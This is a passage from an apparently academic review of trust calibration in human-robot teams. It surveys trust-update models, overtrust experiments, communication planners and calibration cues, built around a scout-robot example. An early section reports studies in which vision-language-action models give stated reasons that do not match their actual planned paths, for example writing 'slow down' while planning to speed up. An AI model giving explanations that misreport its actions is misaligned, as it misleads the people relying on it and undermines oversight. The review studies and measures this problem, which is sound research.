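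One way to test faithfulness is to cut the reasoning short. In *Fast ECoT* (2025), researchers made a model choose its movement after none, some or all of its reasoning steps, and measured how far each movement was from the one chosen after all of them. A large difference means the model depended on the reasoning it had yet to write. With no reasoning, the movement was unusually close to the final one. The researchers think this is because their model was built on OpenVLA, which originally acted without writing any reasoning. A version that reasoned and moved at the same time was generally less faithful, probably because its text lagged behind its movements.

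Another test is to correct a mistake in the text. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a robot arm whose model, DeepThinkVLA, generated a mistaken claim about whether the arm was holding a packet of cream cheese. When researchers corrected the claim and the action it implied, the model's planned movements hardly changed. One example can't show how common this is, but it does show that a teammate could correct a robot's statement and wrongly assume that its behaviour would follow.

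*Do What You Say* (2025) defines a simpler failure, a mismatch between the written plan and the result of the robot's movements. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, measured such mismatches in models that plan a car's path. They checked five links between the scene, the model's description of it, the reason it gave, the manoeuvre it chose and the path it planned. The table shows three of these links for about 20,000 driving scenes in Germany.

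| How the model was trained | Description fits the scene | Reason fits the manoeuvre | Reason fits the path | All five links fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating annotated driving | 48.0% | 95.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Plus a reward for an accurate path | 51.7% | 95.5% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Plus a reward for reasoning like an expert's | 76.9% | 97.4% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Plus rewards for an accurate path and for consistency | 69.2% | 97.3% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

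The stated reason almost always fitted the stated manoeuvre, but it fitted the actual path much less often. This is dangerous for a human teammate, because the displayed text will nearly always make sense by itself. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the fit, but it agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87–95% of the cases they checked.

A teammate most needs an honest explanation in unusual situations, where the models did worst. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their best model's reasoning and planned path were both appropriate in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, an openly available driving model. The difference is about two scenes, which is weak evidence about which model is better. The low scores for both are more informative, though none of the models had trained on generated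 images. In a scene with a cyclist, one model wrote that it should slow down but planned a path that sped up.

A person who reads "slowing down for cyclist" has good reason to stop checking whether the vehicle is braking. None of these tests measured how mismatches between message and action affect people's trust, but there is a clear risk that a wrong message would lead that person to expect the wrong action while feeling better informed than someone with no message.

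Even perfect consistency between a robot's text and its actions wouldn't show that the text guides the actions. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could compute its action without using the text and still produce text that fits. A scout that had learned to follow the left-hand track would turn left every time, and its explanation, "avoiding a ditch", would look right whenever there was a ditch on the right. To tell whether the ditch affected its choice, a tester would have to remove the ditch and see whether the scout still turned left.

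## How trust changes as people work with a robot

When the scout robot sends a message about tall grass, the teammate who receives it already has some history with the robot. They may have watched it cross forty stretches without trouble, or seen it tip into a ditch that morning. Most trust research misses this history because researchers usually ask about trust once, at the end of an experiment, as Guo and Yang (2020) point out in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. If two people both report 70% trust at that point, one person's trust may be rising while the other's is falling.

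### Updating trust after each success or failure

Guo and Yang treat trust as a belief that a person revises each time they see the robot succeed or fail. Two running totals, a and b, stand for good and bad experience:

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a fixed weight to b. The starting values of a and b represent what the person expected before seeing the robot work. Together, a and b define a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and the formula gives its mean.

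A teammate who starts with a = 8 and b = 2 has a trust of 0.80. A success with a weight of 1 raises it to 9/11, or 0.82. A failure with a weight of 3 would instead lower it to 8/13, or 0.62, and the scout would then need 12 successes in a row to get back to 0.80. A veteran with a = 80 and b = 20 also starts at 0.80, but the same failure lowers their trust only to 0.78.

Some evidence supports giving failures more weight than successes. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021), 32 people took batteries apart with a virtual robot, and their trust fell faster than it grew. Perceived reliability and predictability were related to trust while it was growing but not while it was falling. A model with only one weight for successes and another for failures can't represent that difference.

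Unequal weights have an awkward consequence. If the robot's reliability is r, and successes and failures have weights s and f, trust eventually settles at

rs ÷ (rs + (1 − r)f)

This equals r only when the two weights are the same.

| | Reliability | Long-run trust, equal weights | Long-run trust, failures count three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Tall grass | 60% | 60% | 33% |
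| All crossings | 88% | 88% | 71% |

Guo and Yang use the formula to show that trust stabilises with experience. The formula also implies that someone who counts failures three times as heavily as successes will undertrust a robot of constant reliability, however long they work with it.

To test the model, Guo and Yang used data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The drones detected threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%. Guo and Yang predicted each person's later ratings from that person's early ratings and the other 38 people's data. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, significantly lower than that of earlier models. That is accurate enough to help a robot choose when to send a message. But the model predicts the trust people report, not whether they rely on the drones. People also varied a good deal,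 and Guo and Yang sorted them into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers".

### Keeping a separate record for each context

The model assumes that a robot's reliability stays constant, but the scout's reliability changes. Suppose a teammate starts with a = 1 and b = 1, gives successes and failures equal weight, and sees the outcome of all 100 crossings.

| Record | a | b | Trust |
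|---|---|---|---|
| All crossings together | 89 | 13 | 87% |
| Roads only | 77 | 5 | 94% |
| Tall grass only | 13 | 9 | 59% |

A teammate who keeps one record for both roads and grass follows the formula perfectly but still ends up trusting the robot 27 points too much in grass. More experience won't help, because four in five new crossings will again be on roads. Displaying a context label such as "tall grass" before each crossing would help, because the teammate would know which record to consult and then update.

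Separate records take longer to become accurate because each one draws on fewer crossings. If the first five labels in grass were all correct, which has about an 8% chance of happening, the teammate's trust in grass would jump to 86%.

The terrain labels also have to be right. Suppose the software mistakes 5 of the 20 grass stretches for road and gets 3 of those 5 passability labels right. The road record will then show 79 right labels out of 85, or about 93%, so nothing will look wrong. But the software is right on only 60% of the five mislabelled stretches, so the teammate's trust there will be more than 30 points too high.

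### A model based on memory

People don't usually keep running totals. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, use a model without any special mechanism for trust. It stores each experience as a memory with three parts: the cues the person saw, the choice they made and the outcome. It works as follows:

1. Each memory has an activation, log(Σ t^−0.5) plus some random noise, where t is the time since each occasion on which the person had or recalled the experience. An occasion 4 minutes ago therefore adds half as much to the sum as one from 1 minute ago.
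2. A memory loses points for each cue that differs from the present situation.
3. Memories with higher scores get more weight, and the weighted average of their outcomes becomes the expectation.
4. The model picks the option with the best expected outcome and stores the result as a new memory.

In this model, a change of context separates experiences only partly. Suppose the teammate has 80 memories of roads and 20 of grass, all equally fresh, and that in grass each road memory counts a third as much as a grass memory. The expected reliability in grass is then

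(20 × 60% + 80 × ⅓ × 95%) ÷ (20 + 80 × ⅓) = 80%

This is better than the 88% from pooling everything but still 20 points too high. The more a display makes grass seem different from a road, the less the road memories will count.

In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues compared the model with 16 people who searched aerial images for a target. On each trial, people chose between an automated arrow, which was right 70% of the time, and a "Commander" who was always right but took 5 seconds to answer. The display showed the age of the arrow's data, the number of sensors behind it, or both. Together, these two facts determined whether the arrow would be right. Afterwards, people estimated how often the arrow had been right.

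| Average estimate | Age only | Number only | Both, as text | Both, as a graphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 74% | 82% | 80% |
| Model | 77% | 80% | 80% | 81% |

The match is impressive because the researchers used the model's standard settings instead of adjusting them to fit these people. But the match is between averages, which is an easier test than making predictions for individuals, as Guo and Yang did.

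Both the people and the model overestimated how often the arrow was right, probably because they learned its accuracy from the trials in which they chose it. When the model chose the arrow, it was right 77–82% of the time, since the model had learned to avoid it when the cues were bad. An estimate of 80% fits those trials but is too high for all trials combined. Similarly, a teammate on patrol who uses the scout's labels only on roads will see a success rate of about 95% and may expect the same in grass when they have no time to check.

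The model reproduced the effect of the cues less well. When it chose the Commander, the arrow would have been wrong 48% of the time with one cue and 81% with both. People showed no such jump, since they already did better than the model with one cue. Blaha and colleagues suggest that people, who each used all four versions of the display, carried over what they had learned from one version to another. A second cue may therefore help people less than the model predicts.

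### Transfer to other tasks and robots

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied how experience with a robot on one task affects people's trust in it on another. They had 32 people rate their trust in a robot for three tasks, watch it succeed or fail at two other tasks, and then rate their trust again. The study used two robots, one that picked up household objects and moved around a room, and a self-driving car in virtual reality.

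After people watched the household robot do a task, their trust in it to do other tasks of the same kind differed from their trust in it to do the observed task by only 0.28 points on a 7-point scale. For tasks of a different kind, the difference was 1.78 points. Watching the robot changed people's trust in it for both kinds of task, but less for the different kind. After the robot succeeded, trust also transferred more readily to tasks that people thought were easier.

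A sensible teammate would reason this way about the scout, since a good record on roads is weak evidence that it will do well on grass. But how much trust transfers depends on how similar and how difficult the tasks seem, and a flat green field may look as easy as a road. Participants had to sort the tasks by kind and difficulty before rating them, which may have made them pay more attention to the differences than a busy soldier would.

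Soh and colleagues then built models in which a person's experience with a robot on one task affects their trust in it on other tasks, according to how similar the tasks are. These models predicted trust better than models with a single trust score, both for new tasks and for new people.

A single score also predicts people's behavior poorly. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019), 400 people played an online game in which they could let a drone decide where to go or give up points to steer it themselves. After search missions, they moved on to mapping, which needed the same skill but had different priorities, and firefighting, which had similar risks but needed a different skill.

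People's judgments of the drone's skill and of its priorities carried over separately from one task to another. Ratings of its skill changed by an average of 14 points out of 100 between searching and mapping and 17 between searching and firefighting, while ratings of its willingness to take risks changed by 22 and 16. The differences between the task pairs are small, but both are in the direction Xie and colleagues predicted. A combination of overall trust, the drone's perceived skill and priorities, and the person's own preferences predicted whether people let the drone decide much better than overall trust alone. A patrol leader might trust the scout's labels completely but overrule its route because it seems to give too little priority to staying hidden.

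Trust can also spread from one machine to another. Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, showed 600 people animated videos of a self-driving car parking. This raised their trust in a device they hadn't yet seen operate, either another vehicle or a delivery drone. The rise in general trust was not significantly smaller for the drone, even though a drone has little in common with a car. Giving each device its own named character and voice reduced the transfer, but this explained only about 1% of the variation in how much general trust changed.

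These participants watched videos and had nothing at stake, so the effect may be weaker in the field. If it occurs there, a patrol could trust a replacement scout, or the same scout after a software update, because of a record that no longer applies.

### Failures at the start and at the end

In the Beta model, the order of successes and failures affects trust during the interaction but not the final level of trust. The table shows a teammate who starts with a = 8 and b = 2 and sees 18 successes, each with a weight of 1, and 2 failures, each with a weight of 3.

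| Trust | Failures come first | Failures come last |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% |
| After 2 crossings | 50% | 83% |
| After 18 crossings | 75% | 93% |
| After 20 crossings | 76% | 76% |

A questionnaire at the end would miss the difference entirely, although the first teammate might have spent the morning checking everything.

A 2013 experiment by Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues found this kind of masking in people operating a robot remotely. The researchers measured trust both during and after the run. Early drops in reliability reduced trust at the time, but the usual measurement at the end didn't show the loss. Trust also showed inertia, lagging behind changes in the robot's performance. According to Alhaji and colleagues' summary of the experiment, showing people the robot's confidence in its sensor data improved how they divided control with the robot but didn't change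 their trust, so a message can improve reliance without changing trust.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that drops in a robot's reliability affected people's trust and how often they switched its level of autonomy. But people's trust was more strongly related to their own actions than to the robot's performance, which is a problem for any model that updates trust only from the robot's results.

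Unlike the Beta model, the memory model predicts that early failures have lasting effects on reliance. Lebiere and colleagues simulated extra failures of the automated arrow that lowered its reliability from 70% to about 63%. With one cue, the model chose the Commander in 40% of trials when the extra failures were spread throughout, and in 49% when they all fell in the first third. This is probably because early failures made the model use the arrow less, so it observed fewer of the arrow's later successes. Unusually good early performance also did harm, because the model kept using the arrow in conditions where the arrow was normally wrong.

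The effect of early failures on the model's estimates of the arrow's reliability is less clear. According to the paper's text, the failures lowered these estimates significantly, but the paper's table shows estimates of 81–83%, slightly above those without extra failures.

These disruptions were simulated, with no human participants. *The Impact of First Impressions on Human-Robot Trust During Problem-Solving Scenarios* provides some support from an experiment in which 100 people solved a problem under time pressure with a humanoid robot. Whether the robot's first answer was right or wrong significantly affected whether participants followed its later advice. The experiment tested one early mistake, whereas a scout may fail many times. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, note that most research has concentrated on single failures, and they study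 how the type and sequence of repeated failures affect people's views of a robot.

### Following a robot that has already failed

The best-known result on overtrust in robots seems to contradict all these models. In Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), a robot guided each participant to a meeting room, but did so badly for half of them. The researchers then set off fire alarms and filled the hallway with artificial smoke. The robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", pointed towards a route at the back of the building instead of the doorway with exit signs.

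All 26 participants followed the robot (CBS News reported 24). Robinette told reporters that the team had expected people to ignore a robot that had already proved untrustworthy.

In the Beta model, a failure always lowers trust, so either the participants didn't update as the model assumes or they followed the robot despite trusting it less. Their behaviour can't show which, because people under pressure may rely on a robot they doubt, especially one that seems built for the emergency. The participants may also have treated guiding visitors and guiding an evacuation as separate tasks, and judged the robot's record on each separately.

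Urgency probably makes people more willing to trust a robot that has made mistakes. According to Computerworld (2016), people in other experiments without an emergency didn't trust such a robot. But urgency can't be the whole explanation, because the same research group had earlier tested more than 1,000 people in simulated emergencies, and most stopped following the robot after a single mistake. People may behave differently when a physical robot is in front of them, or they may assume that researchers in a real building won't let them come to harm.

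The sample was also small. If all 13 people who had seen the robot perform badly followed it, the true rate could still plausibly be as low as 80%. Even 80% would be alarmingly high for a robot pointing away from a marked exit. The experiment is good evidence that seeing a robot fail doesn't reliably stop people from relying on it, but weak evidence about how soldiers would respond after months with the same scout.

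### A simulated team

Testing every combination of reliability, messages and workload on people would be expensive. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) instead simulates people and robots working on tasks, and the simulated people's trust changes according to fixed rules. Each scenario below had five people and five robots and ran 50 times. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column is calculated from the others.

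| Scenario | Robot reliability setting | Task success | Trust at start | Trust at end | Calibration error | Final trust minus task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 50.8 | 50 | 58.6 | 11.5 | +7.9 |
| Trust recovery | 90 | 63.8 | 20 | 38.2 | 52.1 | −25.6 |
| High workload | 70 | 50.9 | 50 | 61.4 | 8.9 | +10.5 |
| Unreliable robot | 40 | 33.4 | 70 | 73.2 | 33.2 | +39.8 |
| "Optimal" | 82 | 57.0 | 50 | 62.6 | 19.5 | +5.6 |

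Kalluri highlights that trust ended up highest in the least reliable robots and lowest in the most reliable ones. But trust started at very different levels across the scenarios, and the final levels were in much the same order as the starting ones. Showing that unreliable robots attract more trust would require every scenario to start at the same level.

The calibration errors closely match the gap between final trust and the reliability setting. If trust is compared with task success instead, the "optimal" team becomes the best calibrated, and three scenarios change from undertrust to overtrust. Task success is an imperfect benchmark too, because it also depends on the simulated people and the difficulty of the tasks.

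When Kalluri varied one factor at a time, reliability explained 35% of the variation in trust and 93% of the variation in task success. Robots' communication explained 20% of the variation in trust and their transparency 17%, but neither explained more than 3% of the variation in task success. In a separate analysis, the effect of communication on trust didn't depend significantly on how reliable the robots were. Simulated robots that communicated more therefore gained trust whether or not they were reliable, which is the opposite of what a message about tall grass is supposed to do. This may simply reflect the rules Kalluri wrote for the simulation.

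Trust also rose on average in every scenario, even when the robots were set to be 40% reliable. Kalluri set failures to affect trust 1.5 times as much as successes. If only the robots' own results mattered, the trust lost at 40% reliability should be about 2.25 times the trust gained (0.6 × 1.5 ÷ 0.4). In the simulation it was 0.55 times the trust gained, so other parts of the program, such as the robots' messages, must have added a lot of trust. Kalluri interprets the low ratio as a limit on the theory that trust is easier to lose than to gain, but it could equally mean that the program adds trust too freely.

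A simulation like this can show what follows from a set of assumptions and which combinations are worth testing on people, but not whether people follow the same rules. Kalluri compared the program's results with a 2021 meta-analysis of human studies by Hancock and colleagues. The effects of four out of eight factors fell within the expected range, and the order of the effects was roughly right. However, Kalluri had also used that meta-analysis to set the rates at which trust rises and falls, so the comparison is not fully independent. Small p-values also add little evidence, because running the program more times can make almost any difference statistically significant.

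## When the robot should speak, and how it can correct misplaced trust

Whether a warning from the scout robot is worth the interruption depends on what checks and mistakes cost the patrol. The earlier comparison of delays on roads and in grass is one case of a general rule. Suppose that checking a label costs the patrol 1 unit of time or risk, that a check always exposes a mistake, and that acting on a wrong label costs 5. If a label is right with probability r, then

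average cost of relying = (1 − r) × 5

Relying is cheaper than checking when this comes to less than 1, which happens when r is above 80%. The general threshold is

1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of an unnoticed failure)

| | Reliability | Average cost of relying | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 95% | 0.25 | 1 | Rely |
| Tall grass | 60% | 2 | 1 | Check |

A teammate who trusts the scout at 88% everywhere is above the threshold in both places, so they will rely on it in both. On grass, their average loss per crossing will be 2, instead of 1 if they checked. A warning that prompts a check reduces the average loss by 1, so it is worth sending if the interruption adds a loss of less than 1.

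If each interruption carries a penalty of 0.3, warning this teammate at all 20 grass crossings prevents a loss of 20 and adds 6 in penalties, a net gain of 14. Sending a message at all 100 crossings prevents the same loss but adds 30 in penalties, so the patrol would do better with a silent robot.

Errors in trust matter most when they push trust past the threshold. A teammate whose trust in grass is 75% is 15 points too high but will still check, while another 10 points would lead them to rely on the robot. The robot could reasonably ignore the 15-point error, at least until conditions change. If checks became slower and their cost rose to 1.5, the threshold would fall to 70%, and the teammate at 75% would start relying on the robot when they shouldn't.

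A warning helps less if the teammate might have checked anyway or might ignore it. If they would have relied on the label half the time and they heed 80% of warnings, the average benefit drops from 1 to 0.4. The scout may also be wrong about the terrain. A mistaken warning on a road prompts a check with a loss of 1, when relying on the label would have meant a loss of 0.25, so the warning increases the loss by 0.75. If the teammate would otherwise rely on the label and heeds every warning, an interruption with a loss of 0.3 is worthwhile only if the scout is at least 60% sure that it is in grass.

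### Planners that choose between acting and speaking

These sums treat each message separately, but a message can also affect what happens several steps later. Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, describe CommPlan, a planner that takes this into account. A developer gives it five inputs:

- The task, including how each action changes the situation and how to score the result.
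- The available messages. The robot can announce what it will do next, ask where the person is going, or tell them where to work.
- The cost of speaking.
- A model of how the person chooses actions and how messages change those choices.
- The chance that the person will answer a question, and answer it correctly.

The cost of speaking depends on how recently the robot last spoke. If t is the time since the last message and h is the length of the interval in which another message would be annoying, then within that interval

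cost = a × b^(1 − t/h)

In their experiment, Unhelkar and colleagues set a to 1, b to 15 and h to 3 seconds. With these values, the penalty for a second message is 15 immediately after the first, about 6 after one second, 2.5 after two, and 1 from three seconds onwards.

CommPlan uses a partially observable Markov decision process, as did Wang and colleagues' building-search robot. Here the hidden fact is where the person is heading. Every 0.3 seconds, the planner considers 13 possible movements and messages. It estimates the total future score for each, subtracts a penalty for speaking, and picks the best. The robot therefore speaks when it expects the message's benefit to the task to outweigh the interruption.

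Unhelkar and colleagues tested this with 15 people, who made sandwiches while a robot arm poured juice in the same workspace. Each person worked with three versions of the robot: one that was silent, one that followed hand-written rules such as "announce each new activity", and one that used CommPlan. The score penalised time and collisions, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| | Score | Time (seconds) | Messages from the robot |
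|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 | 5.4 |

CommPlan scored significantly better than both alternatives, but the differences in time (p = 0.11) and in people's opinions of the robot were not significant. The robot with hand-written rules had the lowest average score even though it spoke less often than CommPlan, so the number of messages isn't what matters most. The timing of messages may not explain the whole difference in scores, though, because the robot with hand-written rules planned its movements as if it couldn't speak, whereas CommPlan planned movements and messages together.

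CommPlan would need major changes before it could help the patrol. It assumes that the person and the robot can both see the full state of the task, but neither can see a ditch under tall grass. Its messages concern intentions, not reliability, and it has no model of trust. The developers also specified by hand how people respond to messages, because their training data came from three people who worked without messages. A teammate who has had five false warnings will probably respond less than this hand-specified model predicts.

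Other planners address parts of the same problem. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) describes a planner that tracks what each partner has been able to observe, anticipates when their beliefs will diverge, and communicates only if those beliefs need to be realigned. On patrol, the scout wouldn't announce that it had entered grass to someone who had just watched it do so. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) treats a person's willingness to adapt to the robot as a hidden quantity that the robot estimates as they work together. A robot could use this estimate to avoid sending messages to someone who won't adapt.

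The choice of message also matters. In a user study for *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people read parts of a simulated robot's plan step by step and guessed which of three goals it had. Choosing the most informative parts helped them guess the goal. There is less evidence on how often a robot should speak, and *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes the effect of frequency in two-way communication as unexplored.

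### Detecting overtrust from what people do

A planner like CommPlan aims to improve the task. A robot can also aim directly at the teammate's trust, using trust calibration cues, which are messages or signals meant to raise or lower trust towards the robot's reliability. For the scout, the process would be a loop:

1. Estimate trust. The teammate has accepted the last two labels without checking.
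2. Estimate competence. In this grass, labels are right about 60% of the time.
3. Look for a mismatch. At 60%, the teammate should be checking.
4. Choose a cue, such as "grass may hide a ditch, check this one".
5. Observe the response. If the teammate checks the next label, stay quiet. If not, try a different cue or stop the robot.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested a simple version of this loop. They avoided measuring trust on a scale by comparing the machine with the person. In their definition, someone overtrusts a machine if both of these hold:

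- The person thinks the machine is more likely to succeed than they are.
- The person is in fact more likely to succeed than the machine.

Undertrust is the reverse. The first condition is a belief, which Okamura and Yamada inferred from behaviour by assuming that people who hand over a task expect the machine to do it better. This definition misses some errors that count as overtrust under other definitions. For example, someone who believes a 60% reliable machine is 85% reliable, but would succeed only half the time themselves, is right to use it and gets no cue.

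In the experiment, people flew a simulated drone over a road and checked for potholes, either by looking at a photograph themselves or by using the drone's automatic inspection. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but its reliability fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. An on-screen indicator showed the reliability throughout.

The software gave a cue when a person chose automatic inspection in the storm and had already done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. One group got no cues. The others got a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

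| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Right answers, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People without cues barely changed their behaviour, although they could see the storm and the indicator. This suggests that a continuous display of reliability is not enough. All four groups with cues inspected significantly more checkpoints themselves once the storm began, but only the written message led to significantly more manual inspections than no cue. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it mentioned the person's choice, while the other cues were only general warnings.

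The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.18), although people who got the written message were better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them. A real improvement in accuracy still seems likely. In the later part of the storm, people's own inspections were right about 88% of the time, so increasing manual inspections from 22% to 63% should raise accuracy from about 58% to 74%. This is close to the 60% and 72% that Okamura and Yamada observed. The experiment was probably too small to confirm a gain of this size, since the analysis covered only 116 of the 194 participants. Most of the other 78 had steered the drone off the route and run out of time.

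The study doesn't show how well the loop would work with a real robot. The software didn't have to estimate its own reliability, because the researchers controlled the weather and had based the rule on it. Automatic inspection was also faster, so some people may have chosen it to save time, not because they overtrusted it. And the cue appeared only after at least two poor choices, so if the scout followed the same rule, the patrol could end up in a ditch before the cue appeared.

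### Correcting undertrust as well

Okamura and Yamada's next experiment, reported in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020), covered both overtrust and undertrust. Seventy people did a similar task in three stages of eight checkpoints each. For some the weather went from good to bad to good, and for others from bad to good to bad. Half the groups got the written message whenever the software detected either problem.

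| Share of manual inspections | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good: no cue | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, bad, good: cue | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Bad, good, bad: no cue | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Bad, good, bad: cue | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The cue helped people who had started in good weather. When the storm came, their manual inspections rose by 31 points, compared with 5 points for people without cues.

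The evidence on undertrust is weaker. When the weather improved, manual inspections fell by 23 points with cues and 14 points without. Only the fall with cues was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two falls differed. The cues also made no visible difference in the first stage of bad weather, where the rates were 45% and 46%. By the third stage, even people without cues had learned to inspect more in a storm, so cues may help partly by speeding up learning.

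Okamura and Yamada note that people use automation for reasons other than accuracy, and suggest comparing expected utilities instead of chances of success. For the scout, that comparison is the calculation at the start of the section. The software would then stay silent when a teammate has a good reason to save time, provided its calculation reflects what the time is worth to them.

### Predicting whether a cue will help

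Okamura and Yamada's rule responds to past behaviour. The Predictive Reliance Calibrator (Pred-RC), described in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023), instead uses the history of a person's work with an AI system to predict whether they will give the system the next task, both with a cue and without one. It provides the cue only if this should bring the person's rate of reliance closer to the system's chance of success.

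Here is how it might work for the scout, with invented predictions.

| | Chance of success | Predicted reliance without a cue | Predicted reliance with a cue | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 95% | 93% | 80% | Stay silent |
| Tall grass | 60% | 90% | 65% | Give the cue |

In tests, Pred-RC calibrated reliance with fewer cues. However, matching the rate of reliance to the chance of success isn't the best target when failures and checks have different costs. With the costs used here, a teammate in grass who relied on 60% of labels and checked the rest would have an average cost of 1.6 per crossing, compared with 1 for a teammate who checked every label. Trust should match the robot's reliability, but a teammate should usually rely on every label when reliability is above the threshold and check every label when it is below.

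### Planning with a model of the teammate's beliefs

Some planners treat trust as a hidden state. The robot assigns a probability to each possible trust level, updates these probabilities when it sees the person rely on it or take over, and considers how each action would affect trust later. A scout robot with such a planner might take an easy path first, so that its teammate sees it succeed before it needs their cooperation.

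Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, model the person's beliefs about what the robot can do. Their planner represents these beliefs as counts of successes and failures, much like the Beta model of trust. It also learns what the person can do and is trying to achieve.

The planner earns points for completing the task and extra points for accurate beliefs. These depend on the overlap between the chances of success and failure that the person expects and the real ones. If the scout is 60% reliable in grass and the teammate believes 88%, the overlap is

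min(60%, 88%) + min(40%, 12%) = 72%

If the teammate's belief drops to 70%, the overlap rises to 90%. A belief of 50% would also give a 90% overlap, so the planner has the same incentive to correct overtrust as undertrust. It can do this with teaching actions, such as having a robot that can't pick up a packet of sweets hover over it to show the problem.

In the experiment, a person and a real robot collected items from a shopping list that only the person could see. Each was unable to pick up one kind of item. Lee and colleagues recruited 28 people and analysed data from 24. Half of those 24 worked with a standard planner that did not model anyone's abilities. With the new planner, teams scored higher over the last three of five rounds (p = 0.002), and people's beliefs about the robot gradually became more accurate.

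People also reported more trust in the robot that used the new planner (p = 0.037). This was the only significant result among four survey questions, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The more accurate beliefs are better evidence of calibration than the higher trust. It's unclear how much the teaching actions contributed, because the standard robot lacked both these actions and any way to learn what its partner could do.

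### Changing the robot's autonomy instead

Sometimes no message will make it sensible to rely on the robot. Suppose civilians are nearby and an unnoticed failure carries a penalty of 50 instead of 5. The threshold for relying on the scout rises from 80% to 98%, above its 95% reliability on roads. Even if the teammate's trust is perfectly calibrated, the scout should no longer drive there unchecked.

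In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) build this into a framework for missions such as search and rescue. They argue that both the trust a task requires and the trust people have change with the situation. A team can respond by building trust, dampening it, or giving people more control so that the task requires less trust. For example, a slow rover mapping an empty building might work on its own, while an unreliable drone near civilians should hand over control.

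Reducing autonomy can also be cheaper than repeated warnings. Suppose a teammate heeds 70% of the scout's warnings in grass, and each warning costs 0.3. The average cost per crossing is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6

If an operator could steer the scout safely through the grass at a cost of 1.4, taking control would be better. But if the teammate heeded every warning, the average cost would drop to 1.3, and warnings would be better.

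Taking control only helps if the person can do better than the robot. Okamura and Yamada's participants could still see potholes in a storm, but an operator looking through the scout's camera can't see through grass any better than its software can. A sudden change of control can also leave people unsure who is doing what, as two of Senaratne and colleagues' interviewees had found. Webb and Hunt therefore want teams to agree before a mission on when control should change and who is responsible afterwards. They also want robots, however reliable, to pass morally difficult decisions to a person, such as whether to abandon a search to help a civilian.

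A robot's silence can also frustrate people and damage their trust. Webb and Hunt describe an experiment in which 22 people each worked with two mobile robots, and the researchers deliberately interrupted communication in one condition. People found it especially frustrating when a robot was nearby but unresponsive. One participant, imagining a real gas leak, concluded, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." An interruption budget should therefore let the scout confirm that it is still working.

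The framework hasn't been tested as a whole, and its idea of sufficient trust needs to be applied carefully. If a task requires 80% reliability and the scout is only 60% reliable, raising the teammate's trust to 80% would let the task go ahead but would create overtrust. The safe responses are to give the operator more control or choose a different task. Building trust is appropriate only when the robot is already reliable enough and the teammate doesn't yet know it.

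### When to leave low trust alone

A teammate may also check the scout's labels for reasons unrelated to the robot's record. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Khavas and Robinette, 2021) points out that frustration, anger and distraction can look like distrust. It proposes that in such cases a robot should "respect" the low trust instead of trying to repair it, since another message could add to the person's mental load.

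Leaving undertrust alone often does little harm. On roads, the patrol's expected loss is 0.75 higher with an unnecessary check than with relying. If a failure meant a loss of 15 instead of 5, the difference would be only 0.25, less than the 0.3 lost to an interruption. The teammate may also know something that the scout doesn't, such as a report of mines on the road.

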